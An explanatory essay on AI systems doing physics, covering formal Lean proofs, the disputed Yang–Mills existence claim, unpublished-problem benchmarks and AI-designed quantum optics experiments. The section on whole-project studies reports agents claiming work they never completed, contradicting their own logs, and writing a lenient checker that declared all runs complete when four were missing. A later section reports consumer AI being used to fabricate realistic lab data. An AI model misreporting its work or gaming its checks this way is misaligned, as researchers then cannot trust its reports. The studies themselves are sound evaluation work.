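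Tooby-Smith wrote the formal version without extensive use of AI and believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has exposed in a research-level physics paper. He expects little effect on later work, because the error concerns only theories on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many authors consider only the J₄ term. He is more worried that the error turned up in one of the first research papers anyone had tried to formalize. One case can't establish an error rate, but he had chosen the paper because he thought it was likely to be correct.

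### What physicists can and cannot formalize

The translation is part of Physlib, formerly PhysLean, the largest physics library in Lean. Its contributors choose a starting point, label it as input and derive the consequences. In the Higgs example, the inputs include the two fields, the formula for the energy and the definition of stability. Someone else can later derive those inputs from something more basic.

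Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, applies a similar method to the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact result about a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. Physicists accept the result partly because of long, non-rigorous arguments. Douglas replaces those arguments with a short list of named physical postulates and uses Lean to check what follows from them. External review and an independent numerical calculation test the postulates themselves. *Formalization of QFT* constructs a quantum field in four dimensions and proves in Lean that it satisfies a standard set of axioms, though the theory's particles never interact.

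A Lean file can contain anything a theorist can state precisely, including symmetries, equations, approximations and the assumed value of a constant, but it cannot contain the link between its symbols and the world. Physlib represents a Higgs field at one point as a pair of complex numbers, and only detectors, calibration and statistics connect that pair to the particle found in 2012. A user could add the measured Higgs mass of about 125 GeV as an axiom, but Lean would also accept 500 GeV. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim has said that physics has no equivalent of Lean.

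### The Yang–Mills claim

Yang–Mills theory generalizes electromagnetism so that the particles that carry the force can also act on one another. With the symmetry group SU(3), it describes gluons. Physicists have tested its predictions with great precision, but they calculate them using approximations or computer simulations on a grid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof in two parts. The existence part is a proof that, for every symmetry group in a large class that includes SU(3), an exact quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in infinite four-dimensional spacetime. The mass gap part is a proof that the lightest particle in each such theory has a mass above zero.

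On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a rigorous existence proof for several theories in four dimensions. The announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), lists quantum chromodynamics (QCD, the theory of quarks and gluons) and "a unified completion of the Standard Model". OpenAI presented pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks, as a subproblem. Its models produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and the QCD proof on 18 September, and the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof was complete on 16 October.

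The announcement did not claim a mass gap. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* called the result a significant step towards solving the prize problem. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), reported that OpenAI had announced a solution to the whole problem.

OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form an independent review group. He recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI itself published the AI's computer science output but left the release of the physics material to this group.

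On 10 November the five said they were satisfied that the model had proved the existence part. Mint reports that they had checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but held back the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. It was sensible to check the correspondence themselves and leave the individual steps to Lean, because if the definitions and the final statement are right, nobody has to follow a million lines to know that the conclusion holds.

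Critics dispute how much the final statement proves. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit cites the official description of the problem, written by Jaffe and the physicist Edward Witten, which excludes existence proofs by compactness unless other arguments establish properties of the resulting theory, such as a mass gap and agreement with the axioms. To construct the theory, physicists approximate it on a grid, then shrink the grid's spacing and enlarge its volume. Compactness guarantees that some selection of these approximations approaches a limit, but different selections may approach different limits. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has no limit, but its odd-numbered terms converge to 1 and its even-numbered terms to −1. A compactness argument therefore shows that at least one limit exists, but not whether it is unique or what properties it has.

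Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the proof does not claim a unique infinite-volume limit or a mass gap. Woit concludes that OpenAI has proved exactly the kind of existence that the rules exclude. Jaffe co-wrote the rule, so he presumably took it into account and judged that the proof establishes enough about the limit. Lean cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every line of the code and still disagree about what the prize problem requires.

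A commenter on Woit's blog raised another possibility, that the limit could be a theory without interactions, built in a complicated way. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that this happens in φ⁴ theory, a simpler four-dimensional theory. The commenter had not seen a standard list of checks for identifying a newly constructed theory as Yang–Mills.

The group released the remaining material about a month after the announcement, following criticism of the secrecy. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments mostly compare the Lean statements with the written claims, and that those for QCD and the unified theory are highly incomplete. The unified theory has the symmetry group SU(5) but no Higgs field and no account of how its symmetry breaks. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, but this objection is easy to check, and without a Higgs field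 the theory can't be a completion of the Standard Model.

Much of the proof's strategy came from people. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Mint concludes that the key insights appear to be human. Witten told the magazine that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. The AI carried out a very long argument toward a goal that was already set. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap.

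The library *lgt* contains a Lean-checked proof of a mass gap for Yang–Mills theory, but only on a grid and when the force is strong. As Jaffe and Witten explain in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the quantum field behaves almost classically at short distances. Shrinking the grid spacing therefore leads to weak forces, where that proof no longer applies.

### Does the proof make the theory trustworthy?

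Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments, though Mint's headline says that AI has proved it "trustworthy". The proof instead addresses whether there is an exact theory behind the approximations. If someone found a fatal gap in the proof, the predictions would still match the measurements. Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but expects it to change little about how physicists work.

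Mathematical existence is also poor evidence that a theory describes nature. The prize problem covers infinitely many symmetry groups, including SU(17), which describes no known force. Pure Yang–Mills theory contains no matter. Woit points out that OpenAI's SU(5) theory disagrees with experiment even if the existence proof is complete and someone adds a Higgs field.

### Craig's chiral fermions

Woit assumes that OpenAI's SU(5) material draws on Nathaniel Craig's *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026). Craig is a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and also has a position at OpenAI. He wanted to define the Standard Model exactly on a lattice, a grid of points in spacetime. Physicists can already do this for the strong force. The weak force is harder because it is chiral, meaning it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed fermions,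 the particles of matter.

On a lattice with spacing a, the simplest equation for a fermion replaces its momentum p with sin(ap)/a. The two are nearly equal when p is small, but sin(ap)/a is also zero at p = π/a, which produces a second, unwanted particle. In four dimensions there are 15 unwanted particles. Kenneth Wilson added a term, (1 − cos(ap))/a, which is zero at p = 0 and 2/a at p = π/a. This makes the extra particles very heavy but mixes left- and right-handed particles. The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem shows that, under modest assumptions, no lattice equation can simultaneously behave correctly at small spacing, avoid the extra particles and keep the usual definition of handedness.

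Overlap fermions, which Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger introduced in the 1990s, avoid the theorem by changing the definition of handedness so that it depends on the surrounding force field. The set of left-handed states therefore changes whenever the field does. Physicists must sum over those states to calculate anything, but the definition doesn't fix the phase of the sum. They need a rule for the phase that varies smoothly, depends very little on distant parts of the field, respects the theory's symmetry and stays consistent when the field changes and then returns to its starting value.

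Martin Lüscher found such a rule for abelian theories such as electromagnetism, using a method that shrinks the field steadily to zero. In non-abelian theories, which include those of the weak and strong forces, part of the field strength is proportional to the field and part to its square. Halving the field halves the first part and quarters the second, so parts that used to cancel no longer do, and the field strength can leave the range in which the method works.

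Craig's method reconstructs a smooth field from the original lattice, samples it on finer and finer lattices, and compares the left-handed states on each lattice with those on the next. Each comparison contributes a correction to the phase rule, and the proof shows that the corrections add up to a rule with the required properties. The proof first treats an SU(5) theory whose fermions include one generation of Standard Model particles, then restricts the result to the Standard Model's symmetries.

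Craig credits GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with leading the proof. He proposed the strategy and revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, especially Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir. He then combined his own sections with heavily rewritten versions of Astra's text. Craig and his colleagues proposed the tests, which Astra carried out.

All sixteen modules of the Lean version compiled, with no gaps and only the standard axioms. AI agents then reviewed whether the formal statements matched the mathematics in the paper. This review is a weak point because Lean's kernel cannot check the match and the agents may share a mistake. Craig says that much more can go wrong in physics than a failure of logic. He therefore added a two-dimensional version in which Astra could calculate the phases directly and compare them with the predictions. A second construction works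 in roughly the opposite order and agrees with the first up to differences that the theory allows. This is real evidence against errors in the method, though weaker than if another group had done the work.

Craig calls the result a candidate definition, useful in principle rather than in practice. It is still unknown whether the theory has a proper limit as the spacing goes to zero.

As far as Woit knew, Craig had never published on lattice gauge theory before. Woit was interested to see a physicist use AI to replace some of the expertise he lacked, with Astra as a mathematical collaborator. But he judged the result a modest advance on Lüscher's work, in a programme that most researchers had abandoned as unpromising. An outsider may not know why specialists gave up on an approach, and checking a proof in Lean won't reveal the reasons. Craig's best safeguard against missing them was consulting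 Golterman and Shamir.

### A question that a proof can settle

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns quantum computers, but it is a purely mathematical statement. Suppose an algorithm must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of hidden bits, and we measure its efficiency by how many times it looks up a bit. If a quantum algorithm makes T look-ups, each of which can involve many bits in superposition, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that unless such a polynomial barely varies, it has at least one influential bit, meaning a bit that noticeably changes the polynomial's value when flipped.

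According to the conjecture, every polynomial that varies and has low degree has an influential bit. Both conditions are needed. No single bit has much influence on the average of a million random bits, but that average is almost always close to one half. The majority vote of a very large number of bits does vary, and no single bit has much influence on it, but its polynomial has a very high degree. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until what remains barely varies. Its average is then a good estimate of the quantum answer for most inputs.

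*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 and variance at least ε has an input bit whose influence is at least (ε/d)⁷. For a five-query quantum algorithm with ε = 0.1, this guarantees an influence of only 10⁻¹⁴, so the bound has little practical use. But it means that the number of classical queries grows as a power of the number of quantum queries, not exponentially.

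Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, say that David Turturean found the proof with a non-public Anthropic model and a research system built at his company, Physical Superintelligence. Unlike the Yang–Mills proof, this proof soon had readers who could explain it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through it with help from Anthropic's public models and wrote an explanation for other researchers. 72news.ru, relaying New Scientist, names the non-public model as Fable 5.2 and reports that Lean has checked the result. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another proof from the same month.

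The proof settles the conjecture without any experiment. Applying it to a real machine requires assuming that the machine obeys quantum mechanics and that the number of look-ups is a fair measure of the work it does. The theorem still allows large quantum speedups when the input has special structure, such as the repeating pattern that Shor's factoring algorithm exploits. Aaronson told New Scientist that the proof rules out one route to quantum speedups that had already looked unlikely.

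## Unpublished problems: measuring how far an AI physicist can be trusted

A proof was enough to settle the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but no proof or feasible experiment can show that a theory of quantum gravity is right. A physicist who gets such a theory from an AI system may rely on the system's record instead. If its claims have nearly always been right when people could check them, perhaps the physicist should also believe the ones nobody can check. This argument from track record depends on how good the record is and on whether it applies to the new kind of question.

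The record is hard to measure because LLMs learn from much of the published literature, so a correct answer to a published problem may come from memory. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 50 research problems whose answers, as far as they knew, nobody had published.

### Fifty problems and five agents

The organizers asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer gave no hint of the new one. The problems range from fluid flow and bacterial growth to particle physics and black holes. The organizers did not remove problems that AI could already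 solve, because they wanted a fair sample of research calculations rather than a list of AI's weak spots. They estimated that a world expert could solve a typical problem without AI in about a day or less.

Physicists often give an answer as a formula, which can be written in many equivalent forms. Having an LLM decide whether two formulas were equal would have added a source of error, so the organizers asked for numbers. For example, one contributor wanted the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The organizers specified the particle's speed and the solid's properties, then asked for the rate at two masses. An agent is unlikely to guess such a number, and a program can check it. But the program checks only the final answer, so a faulty argument that reached the right number would pass.

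On both tracks, the agents could run code and got no hints. They could search the web on the "realistic" track but not on the "isolated" one.

| Agent | Realistic track | Isolated track |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 (98%) | 46 (92%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 (92%) | 46 (92%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 (68%) | 31 (62%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 (54%) | 25 (50%) |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 (42%) | 26 (52%) |

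Astra's answers cost less than three dollars each on average. Each agent attempted the problems only once per track, so small differences mean little. Even if the problems were a random sample of such calculations, 49 correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. There may also have been some leakage, since some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions.

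Most scores hardly changed when the models worked without web search, although many of the problems need formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of that literature.

### One problem worked through

Near the horizon of some charged black holes, spacetime splits into two two-dimensional parts. One is a sphere of radius R. The other contains time and has constant negative curvature, with radius L. The radii depend on V, the potential energy of the theory's background fields, and on V_BH, which reflects the black hole's charges. One of the 50 problems is to generalize the given equations for this case so that either part can have positive, zero or negative curvature.

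Let k be the sign of the curvature of the part containing time, and k̃ the sign for the other part. The general equations are

V + V_BH/R⁴ = 2k̃/R²

V − V_BH/R⁴ = 2k/L²

As a check, setting k = −1 and k̃ = +1 recovers the equations in the question. If both curvatures are instead positive, with V = 3/4, V_BH = 1 and x = 1/R², the first equation becomes x² − 2x + 3/4 = 0, so x is 1/2 or 3/2. The second becomes 2/L² = 3/4 − x², which rules out x = 3/2 because the right side would be negative. The remaining solution has L = 2 and R = √2.

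An agent might get such neat numbers by luck, so the problem asks for the answer with k = 3 and k̃ = 2. These values make no sense as signs, but they work in the formulas, and a misplaced factor of two would be immediately obvious in the result. The equation becomes x² − 4x + 3/4 = 0, the usable solution is x ≈ 0.197, and the radii are R ≈ 2.252 and L ≈ 2.905.

All five agents solved this problem on both tracks. Only Astra and Opus solved a harder one about the Page time, roughly the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising. The problem is set in four spacetime dimensions, and a published paper treats the five-dimensional case. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote that paper and is a coordinator of TheoPhysEval, needed about a day to adapt the calculation. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without it, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek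 calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces.

### When the answer key is wrong

Astra initially scored lower, at nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The organizers showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's reply was that the mistakes were in the solutions. The contributors rechecked their work and corrected subtle errors, and the corrected answers matched Astra's. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the wrong answers. He now gives Astra one of his old papers a day to check for errors, and says it has comments on almost every one.

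A benchmark can't measure accuracy beyond that of its answer key. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%, and a solver can do better only by repeating the key's mistakes. Correcting the key removed this ceiling, but probably not every error. The organizers had reason to re-examine an answer when Astra disagreed with it. If Astra and a contributor had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have been counted as correct.

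The contributors conceded to Astra because they redid the calculations, not because of its record, and anyone else with the right training could do the same. Their concession does not justify replacing the experts with Astra as the standard. If Astra and an expert disagree about whether a theory of quantum gravity is plausible, there may be nothing to recalculate, and an outsider cannot tell which of them is wrong.

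### What a near-perfect score leaves out

Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. The answers are new and some might be publishable, but none is a breakthrough. Contributors had good reason to withhold their best unsolved questions, and the organizers advised them to publish any important results directly.

Before physicists reach a calculation of this kind, someone has to construct a theory, decide what to ask of it, and turn the question into something a person or machine can calculate. The gluon result had a similar division of labour, with physicists supplying the question. Raju told Kagan-Kans that he plans no second version of the benchmark, because the contributors had already given the hardest well-defined problems they could. Open research would be harder, but he does not consider it an evaluation.

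AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, but Chandra and colleagues know of no comparable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics. They suggest two reasons. In their experience, agents are bad at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is still interesting, as a good researcher would. Agents also seem to lack physicists' taste. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify either observation and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

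The one problem that no agent solved was the reverse of the rest. Agents were given a curve and had to find a differential equation that would produce it, with at most five terms and round coefficients. The contributor's solution used fractional derivatives and a time delay, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation", and other equations could fit the curve too. The organizers would have accepted any good fit, but no agent found one. This problem is the closest in the collection to inferring a law from data. But a single, slightly unfair problem is little evidence about that skill, and in a separate chat Astra did guess that the equation needed both fractional derivatives and a time delay.

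### When the agent has to do the whole project

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, gave agents a larger share of the work. It used 15 unpublished research directions from 10 scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. These were computational projects, not foundational claims, and their subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each of nine agents received an earlier paper with its code and data, a direction for a follow-up, and a full list of the conditions the follow-up had to meet. The agent then had to do the research and write the paper.

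None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. In overlapping counts, the text did not match the code in 90 papers, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two papers contained results that the agent had typed into the program and presented as computed.

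Some failures came from careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at each of two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked the completed runs against the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 records of agents at work and found overly lenient checking in 58.

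The figure of 114 needs some care. A paper failed if it missed a single item on the integrity list, and Astra met 98% of the items on average. Astra also graded the papers, including its own. Scientists checked the grading by reading papers from three of the agents. They agreed with Astra on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal. Among the weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, they agreed on 83% of the points the grading criteria covered, and they agreed 64% of the time on overall quality and impact. But nobody asked them about integrity, so their agreement doesn't validate the figure of 114.

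Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a different model, Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers for integrity using different software, and it passed twice as many. They also traced 256 reported numbers by hand. About four in five of those without proper support were real results from the agent's files, but from a different experiment, measurement or run than the paper claimed. Searching the files for the number would have passed at least 87% of these mislabelled results.

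The integrity rate thus depends on the judge. The finding that the papers missed their scientific goals is better supported, at least for the three agents whose work the scientists read.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects, using 56 tasks that 42 physicists had built from their own research. An agent had to choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper, without seeing the original. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4% of its attempts, and Astra passed 23.2%. On the numerical results alone, Astra passed 39%, far below its score for final numbers on TheoPhysEval. However, the two collections cover different kinds of physics, and having to choose a method can't explain the whole gap.

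The physicists read all 168 of Astra's attempts from one round and decided that the graders had wrongly failed nine. Among the failures, 48% involved insufficiently rigorous reasoning and 34% a lack of physical intuition, while mistakes about physics were less common. A typical lapse in rigour was circular self-verification, in which an agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption, so further checks of this kind increase confidence in the result but provide no more evidence for it.

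*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can fully answer a research question, with the necessary evidence and a justified statement of where the conclusion applies. Seven models, not including Astra, attempted 50 tasks from published work on strong laser fields and related subjects. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached a complete answer in 32.7% of attempts, and did so in all three attempts on only 18% of tasks. It usually set the problem up correctly but supported its explanation of the physics only about half the time. Across all the models, 229 attempts scored at least 8 out of 10 on a list of smaller achievements, yet 83 of these left the main question partly open. An AI did the grading here too, and human experts agreed with 82% of the judgments they reviewed.

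### Two tests of theory-building

Even these projects start from a question that a person has chosen. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two, including formulas for scattering amplitudes, and put a question mark under the third. They think AI cannot pose the right question or find the principle that guides a new theory.

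One proposed test is to withhold a known theory and see whether an AI can rediscover it. For example, a developer could train a model only on texts from before 1911 and ask it to explain gravity. If it arrived at general relativity, it could not have done so from memory. The training text would have to exclude all the later history, because the agents on TheoPhysEval's isolated track reproduced the literature even without web search. One modern footnote in a digitized book could spoil the test. The wording of the task can also give the answer away, for instance by presenting Mercury's orbit as evidence against Newton's theory, a conclusion astronomers struggled with for decades.

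Failure would be hard to interpret, because the surviving older texts may be too few to train a capable model. Success could be misleading if the examiners, who know the answer, gave credit for a vague resemblance. Recovering a formula is also a much easier task. Shalyt and colleagues note that the AI Feynman project recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, but only after people had chosen the variables and prepared the data.

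The other proposal is to build an artificial world with invented laws and let the AI experiment in it. The AI cannot find these laws in the history of physics, and the examiner knows them exactly. Suppose the force between two objects in such a world is 1/r² + 0.001r, where r is the distance between them. An inverse-square law fits within 1% up to r = 2, but at r = 10 it gives only half the true force. An AI that tests only short distances will report the wrong law, even though its data fit that law well. The examiner can check whether the AI tested longer distances and whether its law predicts the results of experiments it has not run.

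An examiner could also build worlds in which two different laws predict the same observations. An agent should answer that the observations cannot distinguish between the laws, and it would fail if it confidently picked one. This would test something close to the problem of interpretation. But people design these worlds, usually with laws short enough to program, so an agent could learn what designers tend to choose and still fail in our own universe, which may require a concept that no designer has thought of.

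### Does the record carry over?

People often extend trust in this way. A department hires a theorist to work on untested ideas because her earlier calculations were good. Richard Dawid's second ground for trusting an untested theory, that earlier theories in the same tradition later passed their tests, also relies on track record. Even when nobody can check a whole claim, somebody can usually check parts of it. The null-cone paper on quantum gravity, a later case, includes ordinary calculations, and Astra's score on TheoPhysEval is a good reason to take such steps seriously. The score is an even better reason to have Astra look for mistakes in them, because a person can then check each objection.

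This support weakens quickly as an argument gets longer. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 30 steps without a mistake only 55% of the time. An early error can also affect later steps, as in TheoPhysEval, where GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the set.

A highly accurate system can also accept more wrong theories than right ones if most of the candidates are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 candidate theories of quantum gravity is right, and that a system accepts 98% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Given 100,000 candidates, it would accept 98 right theories and 1,998 wrong ones. A theory it accepted would have less than a 5% chance of being right, even though the system was as accurate on these candidates as on the problems used to test it.

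There is little reason to expect accuracy to carry over perfectly. Astra's results fell sharply between set calculations and whole projects, where people could still check the outcome. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, treats the related question of when a system's internal measure of success tracks scientific validity as an open problem. Astra's judgment of its own limits is also imperfect. On the isolated track, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

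A bad record is easier to generalize from than a good one. If an agent misreports experiments whose logs anyone can open, a reader should be more suspicious of its claims about things that leave no logs.

Researchers can extend the record towards harder questions by choosing unsolved problems whose solutions people could recognize. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) does this with questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, using several AI judges to review each argument. Success on these problems would be better evidence about research ability than success on adapted calculations, provided that people checked the judges. The approach does not work for interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict the same observations, because there is no known correct answer against which to check a machine's or a physicist's choice.

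## Experiments designed by AI and data faked with it

Physicists can test an experiment proposed by a machine by building it and seeing whether it works, but they have no known answers against which to check claims about what quantum mechanics means. Mario Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, has spent more than a decade on programs that design experiments in quantum optics, the study of light at the level of single photons.

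Krenn's first program, Melvin, was a search routine rather than an LLM. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes giving it a toolbox of optical components and a problem to solve. When Melvin found a useful group of components, it added the group to the toolbox, which sped up harder searches. According to APS Physics' *Computer Chooses Quantum Experiments*, Melvin produced 51 designs for entangled states, one of which gave the state the team was looking for. Krenn still found it hard to understand intuitively why the design worked. By the time *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* appeared in 2020, laboratories had built many computer-designed experiments.

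### How the search works

*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) introduced PyTheus, the software Krenn's group now uses. The main building blocks of its designs are sources that emit photons in pairs, the paths the photons take, and the detectors at the ends of the paths. PyTheus represents a design as a graph. Each point is a path, and a line between two points is a source that sends one photon down each of those paths. Each line has a weight, which determines how likely the source is to emit a pair, and colours, which represent a property of the photons, such as horizontal (H) or vertical (V) polarization.

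The user chooses a target state and can forbid some connections. Suppose the target is an entangled pair of photons on paths 1 and 4,

(|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2

and no source may join those two paths. Paths 2 and 3 carry helper photons, which are always vertical. PyTheus starts with all the permitted lines and calculates the state that results when all four detectors click.

Now suppose four sources are left, joining paths 1–2, 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4. If two sources fire, only two combinations put one photon on every path. Either 1–2 and 3–4 fire, and the photons on paths 1 and 4 are both horizontal, or 1–3 and 2–4 fire, and both are vertical. If nothing in the apparatus reveals which combination fired, the result is a superposition,

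x|HH⟩ + y|VV⟩

where x and y are each the product of two weights. PyTheus scores the design by its fidelity, a measure of how closely this state matches the target. For real weights, the fidelity is

(x + y)² / 2(x² + y²)

which is 0.9 if y is half of x, and 1 if they are equal. PyTheus adjusts the weights to improve the score, then removes lines for as long as the score stays acceptable. The shorter design is easier to build and to understand.

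The simulator assumes that quantum mechanics is right. It also ignores the rare cases in which the sources emit extra pairs. A perfect score therefore means that a design should work if the theory and the approximation hold, and no search of this kind could show that quantum mechanics is wrong.

Someone still has to work out why a design works. Krenn says in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* that this often took his group days or weeks, when they managed it at all. His group has since trained a language model to write readable code for a whole family of experiments, which makes the principle they share easier to see.

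Rana Adhikari's team at Caltech needed months to understand a design that software had produced for LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. The software, which grew out of Krenn's, had added a three-kilometre ring for the light to circulate in. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that the design probably relies on ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that the design would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive.

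### A design that looked wrong

In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Their method, entanglement swapping, starts with two entangled pairs. A Bell-state measurement, made jointly on one photon from each pair, leaves the other two entangled. Physicists first observed this in 1998.

Krenn's group asked PyTheus to rediscover entanglement swapping as a first exercise in quantum communication. Krenn recalls in The Quantum Insider's *Artificial Intelligence Nudges Scientist to Try Simpler Approach to Quantum Entanglement* that the program kept producing a simpler design. He told Quanta Magazine that he was "convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design should work, and the group published it in 2022 as one of the highlights of PyTheus.

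Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University built the four-source design described above, overlapping the photons' paths so precisely that nothing revealed which sources had fired. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) report a CHSH value of S = 2.27 ± 0.08 in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*. That is more than three standard deviations above 2, the limit for local hidden variables, though well below the quantum maximum of 2.83. The fidelity was 0.868 ± 0.007, and anything above 0.5 demonstrates entanglement. When the group stopped detecting one of the helper photons and weakened two of the sources, the fidelity fell to 0.614 ± 0.011, still above that threshold.

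Physicists had thought that entangling photons with no shared past required entangled pairs at the start and a Bell-state measurement. The Nanjing experiment used neither. It relied mainly on overlapping photon paths, which Leonard Mandel and his colleagues had studied in the early 1990s. Wang and colleagues also cite a related but distinct method from 2022. So PyTheus combined known physics in a way that specialists had missed.

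The experiment showed that real sources could be made similar enough for the design to work, which no calculation could guarantee. It did not test quantum mechanics against a serious rival theory. If the entanglement had not appeared, physicists would almost certainly have looked for a fault in the equipment before doubting quantum mechanics.

### Agents that choose the question

Krenn's group had given PyTheus its targets. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, November 2025) describes the group's AI-Mandel, a system that chooses its own targets. Its agents all run on OpenAI's o4-mini model.

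One agent proposes an idea. Its prompt contains three randomly chosen abstracts from quantum physics, examples of what PyTheus can do, and two concepts that a separate program predicts would be fruitful to combine. A second agent judges whether the idea is new, and a third judges whether PyTheus could handle it. Either can send the idea back with criticism. If both accept, another agent translates the idea into instructions for PyTheus and corrects them when PyTheus returns an error.

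The judging agents accepted 187 ideas, and PyTheus found a design for 184 of them. Arlt, Gu and Krenn went through the designs, picked the seven they considered most interesting and developed two into papers, about 1% of the accepted ideas. They think many of the others could also become papers or student projects. Nobody had built any of the seven when the paper appeared.

*Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) came from an idea for extending the Nanjing scheme to groups of photons that together encode protected quantum information. The other paper came from a design for exchanging the states of two distant photons. While analysing this design, the physicists noticed by accident that one component was a new form of quantum teleportation, which AI-Mandel had not identified when it produced the design.

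The novelty check was narrow. The judging agent compared each idea with experiments that people had designed using PyTheus and with the agents' earlier ideas. The proposing agent could also search the literature, but each search returned only three abstracts. An idea could therefore pass even if someone had published it elsewhere. The three physicists made the final decision, and they describe several of the ideas as new to the best of their knowledge.

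PyTheus may also test much less than an abstract claims. One of the seven abstracts says that a network of photons reproduces a topological phase transition, a change in the overall quantum order of a material, as the reflectivity of its beam splitters varies. The agents asked PyTheus only for an entangled pair at the ends of a chain and gave it no reflectivity to vary, so a successful run is no evidence for the phase transition. Arlt and colleagues present a more general version of the idea and describe how to guarantee the effect as an open question.

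### Realistic data without an experiment

An experiment can correct an AI-generated idea only if the reported data came from the apparatus. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) used ordinary ChatGPT to produce data for measurements that nobody had made. One set looked like results from the standard tests of a superconducting qubit, the basic unit of several quantum computers. Its four plots were consistent with a single device and imitated the noise of a common laboratory instrument.

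Their most dramatic example concerned Majorana states, which theorists predict in certain nanowires and which might make quantum computers more reliable. One expected sign of these states is a peak in electrical conductance at zero voltage that stays in place as the magnetic field changes. Frolov and Kravchenko used ChatGPT to alter real measurements, which had an ordinary explanation, until they suggested a major discovery. Most of the data remained genuine, so the change could be hard for software to detect.

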